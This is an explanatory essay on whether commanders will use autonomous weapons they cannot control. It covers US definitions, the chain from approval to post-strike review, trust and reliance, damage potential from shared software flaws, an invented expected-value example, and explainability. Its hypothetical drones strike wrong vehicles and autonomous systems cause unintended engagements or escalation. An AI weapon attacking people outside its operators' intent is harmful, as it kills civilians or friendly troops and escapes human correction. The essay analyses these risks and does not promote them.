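# Commander trust and the controllability of autonomous weapons

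## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does a commander decide about it?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow jobs like destroying radars or shooting down incoming missiles, and some are now adding artificial intelligence so that the weapons can recognise more kinds of target. The operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish broadcaster A News explained in November 2026 after a round of UN talks on the subject.

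The commander is the officer who authorises the weapon's use and sets its limits. The operator activates, watches or stops it under the commander's authority. A commander who cannot tell what a weapon will do has reason not to use it, because it may kill civilians or friendly troops, or miss the enemy, and the commander will have to account for the result. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, made a similar point at a conference in Tampa. He said he could imagine AI determining what to hit, but people would need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". If most officers think as he does, they will not use weapons that nobody can understand, predict or stop, and their caution will prevent some of the uses that campaigners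 want a treaty to prevent.

### Three classes of weapon

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Many people therefore use the US Department of Defense's own definitions, which appear in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. This version replaced one from 2012, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update it again. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, where selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. The weapon's sophistication does not affect the classification, so an autonomous weapon may contain no AI, and a remotely flown drone is not autonomous if its pilot makes every decision.

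The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The 2012 text said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has hardly changed. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, arguably fits the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

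Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons too. They select their own targets, but they are designed so that operators can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon fails. One example is the Phalanx gun on US warships, which in automatic mode finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it from firing.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the directive, it may still track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank those the operator has chosen, decide when to fire, and home in on the target. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries a warhead and dives onto its target, were semi-autonomous. The drone could pursue a chosen target after losing its data link, but a person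 flew it most of the way.

In the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, a "specific target group" means a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than any tank of a given model. The class also includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided crews fire them so that, when the seeker switches on, the selected targets are as far as possible the only ones within its view. If a crew fires the same missile into a crowded area without that care, the seeker may lock on to something nobody chose.

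The same hardware can fall into different classes. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can run the whole mission while a person supervises. Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each attack, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in use. Manufacturers' accounts of their own products are hard to check, as a dispute over another drone shows. The Turkish firm STM states that a human operator carries out the precision strikes of its Kargu-2. After a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya, some analysts concluded that the drone had hunted convoys and retreating fighters there with no data link to an operator. STM rejects that reading. Examining the airframe would not settle the question, because the answer depends on how the unit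 set the drone up and what it allowed the drone to do.

Classifying a weapon as autonomous also doesn't determine how much judgement its use requires. iPRAW, a research panel on the regulation of autonomous weapons, compared two systems that both select and attack targets without human intervention. One shoots down incoming munitions; the other also fires back at their source. Good design and continued supervision might be enough control for the first system. Before the second fires back, someone needs to understand what is at the source, which could be a launcher beside a school, and make a legal judgement.

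### One use of force, from approval to review

US policy requires that every weapon in these classes allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". This means human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, rather than manual control of it. A person must therefore assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, according to a Congressional Research Service (2026) paper on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. In 2019, Australia described a "system of control" to UN experts, in which control is applied at many points in a weapon's life, from design to retirement, as Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) explains. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross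 to divide the question of human control into who exercises it, over what, when and how.

Those questions have different answers at different moments, as a hypothetical case from Just Security illustrates. Aerial reconnaissance finds a particular formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover.

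Approval and training take place years before a brigade encounters enemy tanks. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from senior Pentagon officials, while semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised defences go through ordinary procurement. The armed services then train and certify the operators, and they must also make sure that commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. A brigade commander makes none of these decisions but must work with the results. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, can ask for capabilities they need, but they may not let their forces use a weapon outside its approval. If the Pentagon approved the swarm as semi-autonomous, the brigade may not let it attack whatever tanks it finds, even if the software would allow it.

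The brigade commander has the most freedom during planning. The staff can choose artillery over drones, pick another target or wait. If they choose the swarm, they decide where it may look for and attack targets, and for how long. These limits are the part of the commander's intention that still applies when nobody is watching, because the directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input.

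The commander then decides whether to authorise the strike, weighing the latest picture of the area against the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when forces may fire). At this point the commander can still easily refuse, ask for a fresh reconnaissance pass or shrink the search area. If the drones will fly beyond radio contact, this is the commander's last chance to decide anything about the attack.

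The operator activates the weapon. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. The commander can cancel the operation with an order before launch. After launch, the commander can act only through the operator, who can reach the drones only through whatever link still works.

The class of weapon matters most during supervision, when the drones reach the area and the formation is gone. With a semi-autonomous swarm and a working link, the operator looks again and selects new targets from the tanks there. With an operator-supervised swarm, the drones select the targets, and the operator has to notice a bad choice in time to stop the attack. With no link, only the limits set during planning constrain the drones. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly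 belonged to the original formation, since the commander's judgement, even if sound at the time, was about a group that no longer exists.

The Pentagon expects the operator's role to change. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon's targeting guidance, revised in April 2026, says that a human initiates actions in current practice and describes future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

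After a strike, the commander reviews it and can tighten the limits for the next mission, ask for retraining or stop using the weapon. To do that well, the commander needs to know how the weapon behaves elsewhere. The directive calls for continued monitoring after fielding so that changes in the weapon or its surroundings lead to new tests, but this may not always happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of officials on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten is a small sample of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Without monitoring, though, a commander may first learn of a fault from an accident in his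 or her own unit.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

At each of these steps a commander may trust the weapon or doubt it, and either way may choose whether to rely on it. Suppose the captain of a warship has watched her missile-defence gun hit every target in exercises on the open sea. She now trusts the gun, meaning she believes it will do what she intends. She relies on it when she switches it to automatic, which she might do even without trusting it if missiles were coming and she had nothing better. If the ship then enters a strait full of airliners and fishing boats, her trust is calibrated if it matches how reliable the gun is there, which the exercises may not have shown. The gun is controllable if its crew can direct it, limit it and stop it in time, regardless of how much she trusts it.

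Reliability and use can combine in four ways.

| | The commander uses the weapon | The commander leaves it unused |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable in these conditions** | Sound use | Disuse: the force gives up a benefit it could have had |
| **Unreliable in these conditions** | Misuse: the force depends on a weapon that may fail it | Sound refusal |

The terms misuse and disuse come from research on automation in general. In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley reviewed studies of how people work with automated systems. They used misuse to mean overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or bias their decisions. Disuse is the opposite fault. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) describe disuse as under-use and say that both faults are common.

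*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives civilian examples of too much trust and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the gains the controllers could have brought.

The table simplifies real decisions. A captain who knows that her gun is erratic may sensibly switch it on over an empty sea while standing ready to override it, which is hardly misuse. A commander may also leave a dependable weapon unused because the mission does not call for it. Parasuraman and Riley found that workload and risk, as well as trust, influence whether people use automation, and that these factors interact and individuals differ so much that use is hard to predict. This makes it hard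 to support any claim that commanders as a group will refuse a certain kind of weapon.

### The claim as four premises

Taken apart, the claim that commanders will not use weapons they cannot control rests on four premises.

1. Control matters to usefulness. A weapon that a commander cannot direct, limit or stop is worth little in war, or nothing. Australia took the strong form of this view at a UN meeting in Geneva, where its delegation held that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility", as the Australian Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* records. In the same statement it called a ban premature.
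2. Understanding gives control. Commanders who can foretell what a weapon will do, and grasp why, can set limits that hold. Those who cannot are guessing.
3. Commanders answer for results. When the weapon hits the wrong target, the law or the chain of command will hold the commander to account, and the commander knows it.
4. Commanders act on their doubts. An officer who distrusts a weapon will leave it unused, or restrict it until the doubt is gone.

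The premises about usefulness, understanding and responsibility give commanders reasons for caution. The last premise, that commanders hold back weapons they doubt they can control, can be false even if the others are true, because an officer may have doubts and use the weapon anyway, under orders or because the enemy is close. An officer who trusts a bad weapon has no doubts to act on. Armed forces also shelve weapons because of cost, rivalry between services or a change of plan, so a shelved weapon supports the claim only if someone held it back because they doubted they could control it.

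## Why would a weapon that cannot be controlled be of little military use?

Commanders use force for a purpose, such as taking a bridge or opening a path through an enemy's air defences. A strike that does not serve that purpose wastes a munition and may make the purpose harder to achieve. This military reason for controlling weapons does not depend on the law of armed conflict or on objections to machines killing people.

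American officials made this case in August 2018 to the UN experts who discuss autonomous weapons. According to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the key issue is whether machines help to carry out what commanders and operators intend. The Pentagon calls the opposite an "unintended engagement", meaning force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, or that does more collateral damage than the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon can cause one without malfunctioning, for example if the two sides agree a ceasefire after launch and the weapon then destroys the target its crew chose.

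### What misdirected force costs

Misdirected fire often hurts the commander's own troops. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, his radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all indicated that the enemy was in the same place, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos concludes that in close ground combat AI should inform the decision to kill but never make it. His story is better evidence of the harm misdirected fire does than of how well people direct it, since the judgement that failed was his own. He grants that AI might have changed the outcome by flagging contradictions between his sources.

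Other units also have to plan around a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how, a day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died in that incident. A weapon can also disrupt operations without firing. Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likens an armed machine that has stopped responding to commands to a "mad guard dog". It would have much the same effect as an accidental minefield, possibly over a far wider area. Equipment that works properly on its own can still cause trouble when it works badly with other equipment. CNA (2017), an American defence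 research organisation, found that such problems already made US forces less effective and raised the risk of friendly-fire and civilian deaths, and it warned that autonomous systems could make them worse.

The worst outcome would be a war that nobody ordered. Scharre imagines a government that sends an autonomous radar-hunting drone to patrol a disputed area during a crisis. The drone finds an enemy radar, which would be a legitimate target in wartime, and starts hostilities by attacking it, even though it has not malfunctioned.

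Control over a weapon's effects can also let a commander attack targets that would otherwise be off limits. When David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, the Iraqi military put air-defence weapons next to sites that the coalition would not damage. He could not lawfully have attacked these weapons with ordinary bombs, so his aircraft destroyed them with inert bombs, which contain no explosive. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula uses this example to argue that autonomy will make attacks even more precise, and he opposes a ban on autonomous weapons.

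### Why officers want such weapons and still hesitate

The legal scholar Corn (2016) writes in *Autonomous weapons systems* that commanders at all levels "covet" technology that achieves their objectives with little or no risk to their own troops. He argues that the main limit on replacing soldiers with technology has so far been the ability to control a weapon's effects after it is used.

Corn compares two weapons that cannot tell friend from enemy, or soldier from civilian. An anti-personnel landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, and many military leaders doubt that its tactical benefit justifies the danger to civilians and friendly troops. The Phalanx gun cannot make these distinctions either, but navies accept it because almost the only thing that flies fast and low at a warship is a missile. Landmines still have some military supporters. The United States refused to join the treaty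 that bans anti-personnel mines, and Corn explains that it relied on better technology and restrictions on where troops could lay them to make the risk acceptable.

Corn also points out that commanders have never had complete confidence in soldiers, who must use their own judgement in combat and sometimes use it badly. A commander can therefore sensibly use a new weapon that is not perfect. Corn expects autonomous weapons to attract military leaders, but thinks some may be reluctant to replace human judgement with AI. He calls any forecast of their response speculative.

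*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board, describes commanders and operators who were already hesitant about simpler machines because they did not trust autonomous functions to work as intended in all situations. The armed forces were making too little use of proven functions such as automatic landing and returning to base after losing communications. The board thought some of the distrust was mistaken, because some military leaders pictured computers "taking uncontrolled action" when people supervised every such system at some level. But it also found that many designs coped badly with situations their designers had not foreseen, and it linked platforms with more autonomy to friendly-fire deaths.

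Four years later, the Defense Science Board returned to the subject in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). It wrote that the person who decides to send a system on a mission must trust it, and that people or other machines must be able to step in and correct or stop it, because something will go wrong sooner or later. The board was urging the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, and it thought the ability to intervene would get the systems into use.

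### How damage builds up before anyone can stop it

Scharre's 2016 study explains why a failure in an autonomous weapon could be worse than the same failure in a semi-autonomous one. He sets law and ethics aside and assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions. For effective control, the operator must be able to predict how the weapon will behave where it is used, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it does.

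He calls the harm that a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it its "damage potential". This depends on the size of the warhead and the kind of target, and also on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can roam. Scharre gives no formula, but a rough one would be:

harm = h × min(m, r × t) × n

Here h is the harm from one wrongful attack, r is the number of attacks per minute, t is the number of minutes before someone stops the weapon, m is the number of munitions it carries, and n is the number of weapons failing in the same way. The term "min" takes the smaller of two numbers, since a weapon cannot fire more than it carries. Suppose a drone with six missiles fires one a minute at the wrong things. If an operator stops it after two minutes, there will be two wrongful attacks. If the operator has no link to the drone, there will be six, and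 if twenty drones without a link share the fault, there will be 120.

Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same seeker to find enemy radars. Two exist and two are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Freedom to search | What happens if the seeker mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile (semi-autonomous) | About four and a half minutes, towards a known or likely radar | One wrong hit, after which the crew can stop firing |
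| Harpy (autonomous, single use) | More than two and a half hours over a wide area | One wrong hit per Harpy, but the crew may be unable to recall those already in the air |
| Drone whose operator approves each target | A wide area, but each attack goes to one approved target | Perhaps one stray missile, after which the operator can halt attacks |
| Drone that attacks without approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles | Wrong hits until the ammunition runs out |

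The number of weapons matters because identical software has identical flaws. One soldier may shoot at the wrong people, but thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make the same mistake at the same time, whereas computers running the same software can. Scharre notes that eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, because testing had not revealed how the software would react to the crossing. An enemy who finds such a flaw in a weapon has a strong reason to exploit it across the whole fleet. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* identifies friendly fire at machine speed as a reason for armed forces to keep people involved in the decision as a fail-safe.

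Human involvement does not always prevent the first error, and it did not prevent either of the Patriot shootdowns. But the crews then halted the system, and Scharre argues that a Patriot nobody could stop might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft. He also concedes that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control. Damage potential measures only how bad a failure could be, so a commander also has to weigh how likely a failure is.

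### An invented example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a commander can send either an autonomous drone or a remotely piloted one against a target. Destroying the target earns 10 points, a wrongful strike on civilians or friendly troops loses 300, and a harmless miss scores zero.

The remotely piloted drone hits with probability 0.7 and strikes wrongly with probability 0.001. Its expected value, the average result over many missions, is 0.7 × 10 − 0.001 × 300 = 6.7.

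The autonomous drone hits with probability 0.9. If q is its probability of a wrongful strike, its expected value is 9 − 300q. It beats the piloted drone only if 9 − 300q is greater than 6.7, so q must be below 2.3 ÷ 300, or about 0.77%. One wrongful strike in every 130 missions would cancel the advantage of its much better aim.

Now suppose the commander knows only that q lies between 0.1% and 5%. The autonomous drone may then be worth anything from 8.7 to −6. If she treats every rate as equally likely, the average rate is 2.55% and the expected value is 1.35, so she should send the piloted drone. If the true rate is 0.1%, she gives up two points a mission by doing so, but she cannot know that the rate is that low.

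Expected values also don't show the danger of shared flaws. Suppose q is 0.5%, which makes the autonomous drone worth 7.5, and she sends a hundred of them on each mission. If the drones fail independently, she can expect one wrongful strike every two missions. If they share a flaw that appears once in 200 missions and affects them all, the long-run average is the same, but a hundred wrongful strikes happen on a single day. That could end an offensive or break up an alliance, in which case a penalty of 300 points per strike would understate the harm.

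### When close human control loses the battle

The piloted drone's link, which the example assumed would work, may fail in a war against a capable enemy. The Defense Science Board warned in 2012 that most American experience with unmanned systems came from places where nobody challenged US control of the air, and it listed jamming among the systems' vulnerabilities. In 2016 it listed intermittent communications and the need for rapid decisions among the conditions in which autonomy is most valuable.

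If the enemy jams the link completely and the piloted drone can do nothing, its value falls to zero, and the autonomous drone is worth sending whenever q is below 3%. For the commander who knew only that the rate lay between 0.1% and 5%, the autonomous drone had an expected value of 1.35. That was too low when the piloted drone worked, but it is better than zero. She can therefore sensibly refuse the autonomous drone while the link works and launch it once the link is jammed, even if she has learned nothing new about it. If the target's escape would also harm her, as when the target is a missile heading for her ship, she should accept a still higher rate.

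Missile defence is the clearest case in which requiring human approval for every shot could be dangerous, because a captain might respond too slowly to save the ship. In its 2018 paper, the United States argued that less human involvement can sometimes be more appropriate, citing Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as systems that can strike incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

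Swarms could spread the same pressure to other kinds of fighting. Heins (2018), a US Air Force major at the Naval War College, argues in *Letting Go of the Loop* that commanders must give up some control or face more effective weapons in enemy hands. He describes an attack on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 by thirteen drones carrying explosives. Russia stopped the attack, but three of the drones still exploded when they hit the ground. Heins calculates that at that rate 300 out of 1,300 would have exploded, and he estimates that a thousand drones would cost about $1.5 million. His arithmetic is crude, since a drone that explodes on the ground has not necessarily hit anything valuable, while a larger raid might have overwhelmed the defences altogether. Even so, a defender who has to approve each shot would have difficulty against a raid of that size.

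Heins adds that an enemy who automates the decision to kill may act faster than American commanders can respond. Deptula argues similarly about the whole sequence from finding a target to assessing the strike, and warns that Russia and China have made too much progress for the United States to opt out. Senior officials have disagreed about this. A later briefing by Scharre (2018) quotes Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, as saying in 2016 that others would be less constrained and "we're going to have a fundamental disadvantage if we don't" do the same. In the same briefing, General Paul Selva, the second most senior US military officer, supports keeping humans in the decision to take lethal action.

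Commanders already use many weapons that they cannot recall after firing, such as artillery shells. Deptula lists air-to-air missiles that guide themselves to their targets and the Javelin anti-tank missile, which needs no guidance from its crew after launch. Australia's claim that uncontrolled systems have "no military utility" is therefore wrong if control means being able to stop a weapon at any moment.

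The argument from speed has a weakness, because the enemy's machines will be fast too. Two fast weapons that react to each other could do great damage before either commander understood what was happening. Something similar happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes and automated trading at least made the fall worse. Scharre observes that regulators can impose automatic halts on stock markets, but nobody can do this in a war. Speed is a good reason to let a gun shoot down missiles, but a weaker reason to let a drone choose what to attack in a crisis.

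### Control through limits set beforehand

Those who favour control can reply that a commander may exercise it before launch, and the 2018 United States paper describes two ways to do so. The commander can confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery crews shell an area of ground. Or the commander can limit it to targets with a particular signature, such as military radar emissions, which civilian objects generally lack. American officials rejected "human control" as the aim of international talks partly for this reason. They also argued that an operator who reflexively approves every strike has control of the weapon but exercises little judgement.

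*US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists several uses of autonomy, including attacking specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of when activating the weapon. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2016 that any use of autonomy must come under a system of command that sets objectives, methods and explicit limits.

Such limits reduce the damage a failure can do. In the rough formula above, a shorter flight lowers t, fewer missiles lower m, and launching a few drones at a time lowers n. They can also make the failure rate less uncertain. Suppose the commander in the invented example confines the autonomous drone to a stretch of coast with no civilians or friendly troops nearby. She gives up some targets, so the probability of a hit falls from 0.9 to 0.85, but she can now be confident that the wrongful-strike rate is no higher than 0.5%. The drone is then worth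 between 7.0 and 8.2, so even its lowest value is above the piloted drone's 6.7.

Some advocates of autonomy accept this kind of control. Heins thinks commanders "are right to be wary" of losing control, and proposes that they set a mission's parameters and let the weapon work within them, starting with defensive weapons. Deptula says designers can build in appropriate levels of human oversight. They disagree with more cautious officers largely about where preset limits are good enough.

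Limits work best where the surroundings are simple and change slowly. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in a city street, where a child crouching by the road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Restricting the weapon to a set area or a particular radar signature would not help it distinguish between these cases. A limit can also go out of date. A commander who has lost contact with a weapon cannot update it to account for a ceasefire, or for refugees who entered the area after launch. This matters less on shorter missions, which is one reason a missile that flies for four minutes worries commanders less than a drone that searches all day.

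## What must a commander understand about the weapon?

Limits set before launch protect people only if the commander knows roughly what the weapon will do within those limits. A commander who sends a drone along an empty stretch of coast may need to know little more than its range and endurance. Before sending the same drone over a town, she also needs to know what it might mistake for a target.

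For some weapons this knowledge comes easily. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes systems that fire at incoming munitions. Their users know roughly where the force will fall and are close enough to notice a change and switch the system off. They can also grasp what might trigger the system, because its targets are defined by a fixed and fairly simple description. Users have none of these advantages with a drone that searches a wide area for vehicles, using software trained on pictures to recognise military ones.

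### Predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines two properties widely considered vital in military AI. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can follow why it does so. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on the governance of military AI, says diplomats often discuss both under the heading of transparency, along with explainability, interpretability and reliability. But a weapon can have either property without the other.

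Engineers could build two versions of a drone that flies to an area marked on a map, picks one vehicle and destroys it. The first runs on learned software. In a thousand trials over the same training ground, it always attacks the tank and ignores the lorries, but nobody can say how it tells them apart. Over that ground it is predictable but not understandable. The second follows one written rule, which is to attack the hottest vehicle in the area. Any soldier can understand the rule, but the commander cannot predict which vehicle will be hottest when the drone arrives. It might be a tank, or a bus that has just climbed a hill.

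The rule-following drone is technically consistent, meaning that it makes the same choice whenever it is shown the same scene. It is unpredictable in use because the scene keeps changing. An engineer can therefore report truthfully that it performs the same way every time, even though the commander is right that nobody knows what it will hit. More software tests would not help her predict that. She would have to learn more about the traffic or shrink the box until it holds only tanks.

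Predictability also comes in degrees. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, defines a predictable weapon as one that behaves as anticipated within the limits of the task its designers had in mind. Even then, an unexpected event can change what it does. Disagreements about how much a commander must know are mostly about what she needs to know when the weapon operates near the edge of those limits, where the designers' assumptions start to fail.

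In a hypothetical case, an army has a drone that hunts gun trucks, pickups with a heavy gun mounted behind the cab. The developers trained and tested it in the desert, where 99 of every 100 attacks hit a gun truck. The fighting has since moved to a town, and the army wants to send the drone there. Nobody has noticed that the software identifies gun trucks by a warm engine with something long behind it. Only gun trucks fitted that description in the desert, but in the town it also fits builders' vehicles carrying pipes and ladders.

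### Is a good test record enough?

A commander may need only good evidence that the weapon works in the conditions where she will use it. People rely on aspirin without knowing its chemistry, and soldiers rely on one another without knowing one another's thoughts. The philosopher Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust has never required transparency. He thinks people can reasonably call an opaque system capable and reliable if it passes tests in a great many conditions.

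A careful supporter of this view would not send the drone into the town just because it had worked in the desert. The army would first have to test it again in a town. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a given task and a particular user, not in general. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists misclassifying targets in unfamiliar conditions as one of the dangers. In a later study for UNIDIR about the data autonomous systems depend on, Holland Michel warned that these systems will not always perform in the field as they did in testing.

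Suppose it does, and 5% of the attacks hit the wrong vehicle. The commander might accept that rate for an urgent mission. But nine-tenths of the test attacks took place on open roads, where the error rate was 1%, and the rest in market streets, where it was 41% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%). If she sends the drone to the market, she should expect about two in five attacks to hit the wrong vehicle, which she couldn't tell from the overall rate alone.

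If the testers reported the two kinds of street separately, she would know to avoid the market, but someone would first have to suspect that the kind of street matters. Testers could also sort the results by time of day, weather, vehicle colour and many other factors, and they can't fly enough tests to cover every category. A test record is therefore enough when the conditions of use closely resemble those of the test, as they may for a gun that shoots at missiles over open water. In a town, someone needs an idea of what the drone responds to before they can tell which differences from the test conditions matter.

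### Why reasons matter

If the developers find out that the drone responds to long objects behind warm engines, the commander can foresee trouble at the market, at a building site and outside a plumber's shop, even where nobody has flown it. An error rate alone would not help her do this, because it only records how often the drone has failed in the past.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, raises the same worry in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), which sets out ten questions about unexplainable AI. He asks whether good test results can justify using a system that may be "reaching those right answers for wrong reasons" and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results. The gun-truck drone failed in this way in the desert. Richard Moyes and his colleagues at Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, argue that users who don't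 understand a system well enough also lose the ability to predict what it will do. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes a legal requirement of "explicability", which would rule out some kinds of weapon.

Others want an explanation after a death. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) opens with a passage by Liz O'Sullivan, who had quit her job in protest at her company's work. When people ask why an autonomous weapon killed someone, O'Sullivan writes, "the complete lack of an answer simply will not do". An investigator with a month to spend could perhaps explain an attack after it happened, but a commander deciding whether to launch needs a general account of what sets the weapon off.

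Researchers hope to supply both through explainable AI, meaning systems that explain their behaviour in terms people can understand. According to Lawfare, military officials have hesitated to deploy autonomous weapons largely because the algorithms are opaque, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, considers explainable AI essential for soldiers to understand and appropriately trust their machines. In the town, an explanation might be a picture with the pipes highlighted, from which an operator would see at once that the drone had made a mistake.

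Wood doubts that explanations will settle the matter. An explanation can be as hard to follow as the system it describes, and it is useful only to someone who already trusts it. He suggests that a system offering no explanations may sometimes earn more trust than one offering bad ones, because people can see that they must judge for themselves. Explanations could also give operators a false sense of security and weaken their own sense that something is wrong. Whether they do depends partly on how displays are designed, and Wood thinks only research on real teams of people and machines can answer the question.

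A commander need not follow every calculation to understand the weapon, however. Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people can always understand software at a higher level, either by its design and purpose or by its inputs, outputs and results. He blames institutions for much of the opacity that people attribute to the technology. If a commander cannot learn why the drone attacks vans, the cause may be mathematical, or the manufacturer may be refusing to share its training data. In either case, she has no use for the software's millions of internal numbers, and it would be enough if someone could tell her that the drone mistakes pipes for guns.

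### A handler's familiarity

Wood's own answer is that people should learn a weapon's habits by working with it, as a handler learns a dog's. Soldiers have long trusted dogs in war, although dogs are opaque and sometimes disobey. A pet's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing far less about why animals behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders likewise learn to sense when something is wrong with their machine before they can say what.

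He wants the people who will use an AI weapon to be present during its training. They should know the data, see the mistakes the weapon makes and how engineers correct them, and try to trick or "break" it themselves. In the field, the handler decides whether conditions are safe enough to release it and halts the strike if they are not. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find out what went wrong. Training affects how a dog does a job as well as whether it can, so a handler who knows the dog's training knows what to expect. Told to fetch, a hunting retriever bolts straight for the object, while a guide dog first makes sure that its owner is safe.

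In the gun-truck case, a good handler might have parked a van loaded with pipes on the desert range as a test, and the army would have learned of the flaw before the drone went near a town. If she never thought of that, she has a feel only for how the drone behaves in the desert. Wood accepts that people who know a system well also know they can't be sure of it in a new environment. Her familiarity with the drone gives her a good reason to keep it out of the town, but she can't use it to predict what the drone would do there.

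Commanders who become familiar with a weapon may also come to trust it before they can predict what it will do. Wood concedes that owners who know their pets well do not always predict their behavior correctly, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. A handler who has grown fond of a machine may be less likely than others to doubt it. Wood describes a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot, and he worries that such attachment would defeat the purpose of sending machines into danger in place of people.

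The comparison with dogs fails in other ways. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, which a handler can learn to see coming, but software makes them because of programming errors, bad or poisoned training data, or enemy jamming, and it may show no outward sign. As Wood points out, one dog's mistake also doesn't spread to other dogs, whereas networked weapons can share theirs. A software update could also change the drone's behavior overnight without changing its appearance, so the handler's experience with it would no longer be a reliable guide.

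In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) illustrate how easily people misread a machine's habits. They imagine a self-driving supply vehicle that always stays near the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software gives extra weight to familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers decide that it likes him and start treating it like a military working dog. They can predict the vehicle quite well until something changes the data, and then their belief that it likes the sergeant will mislead them.

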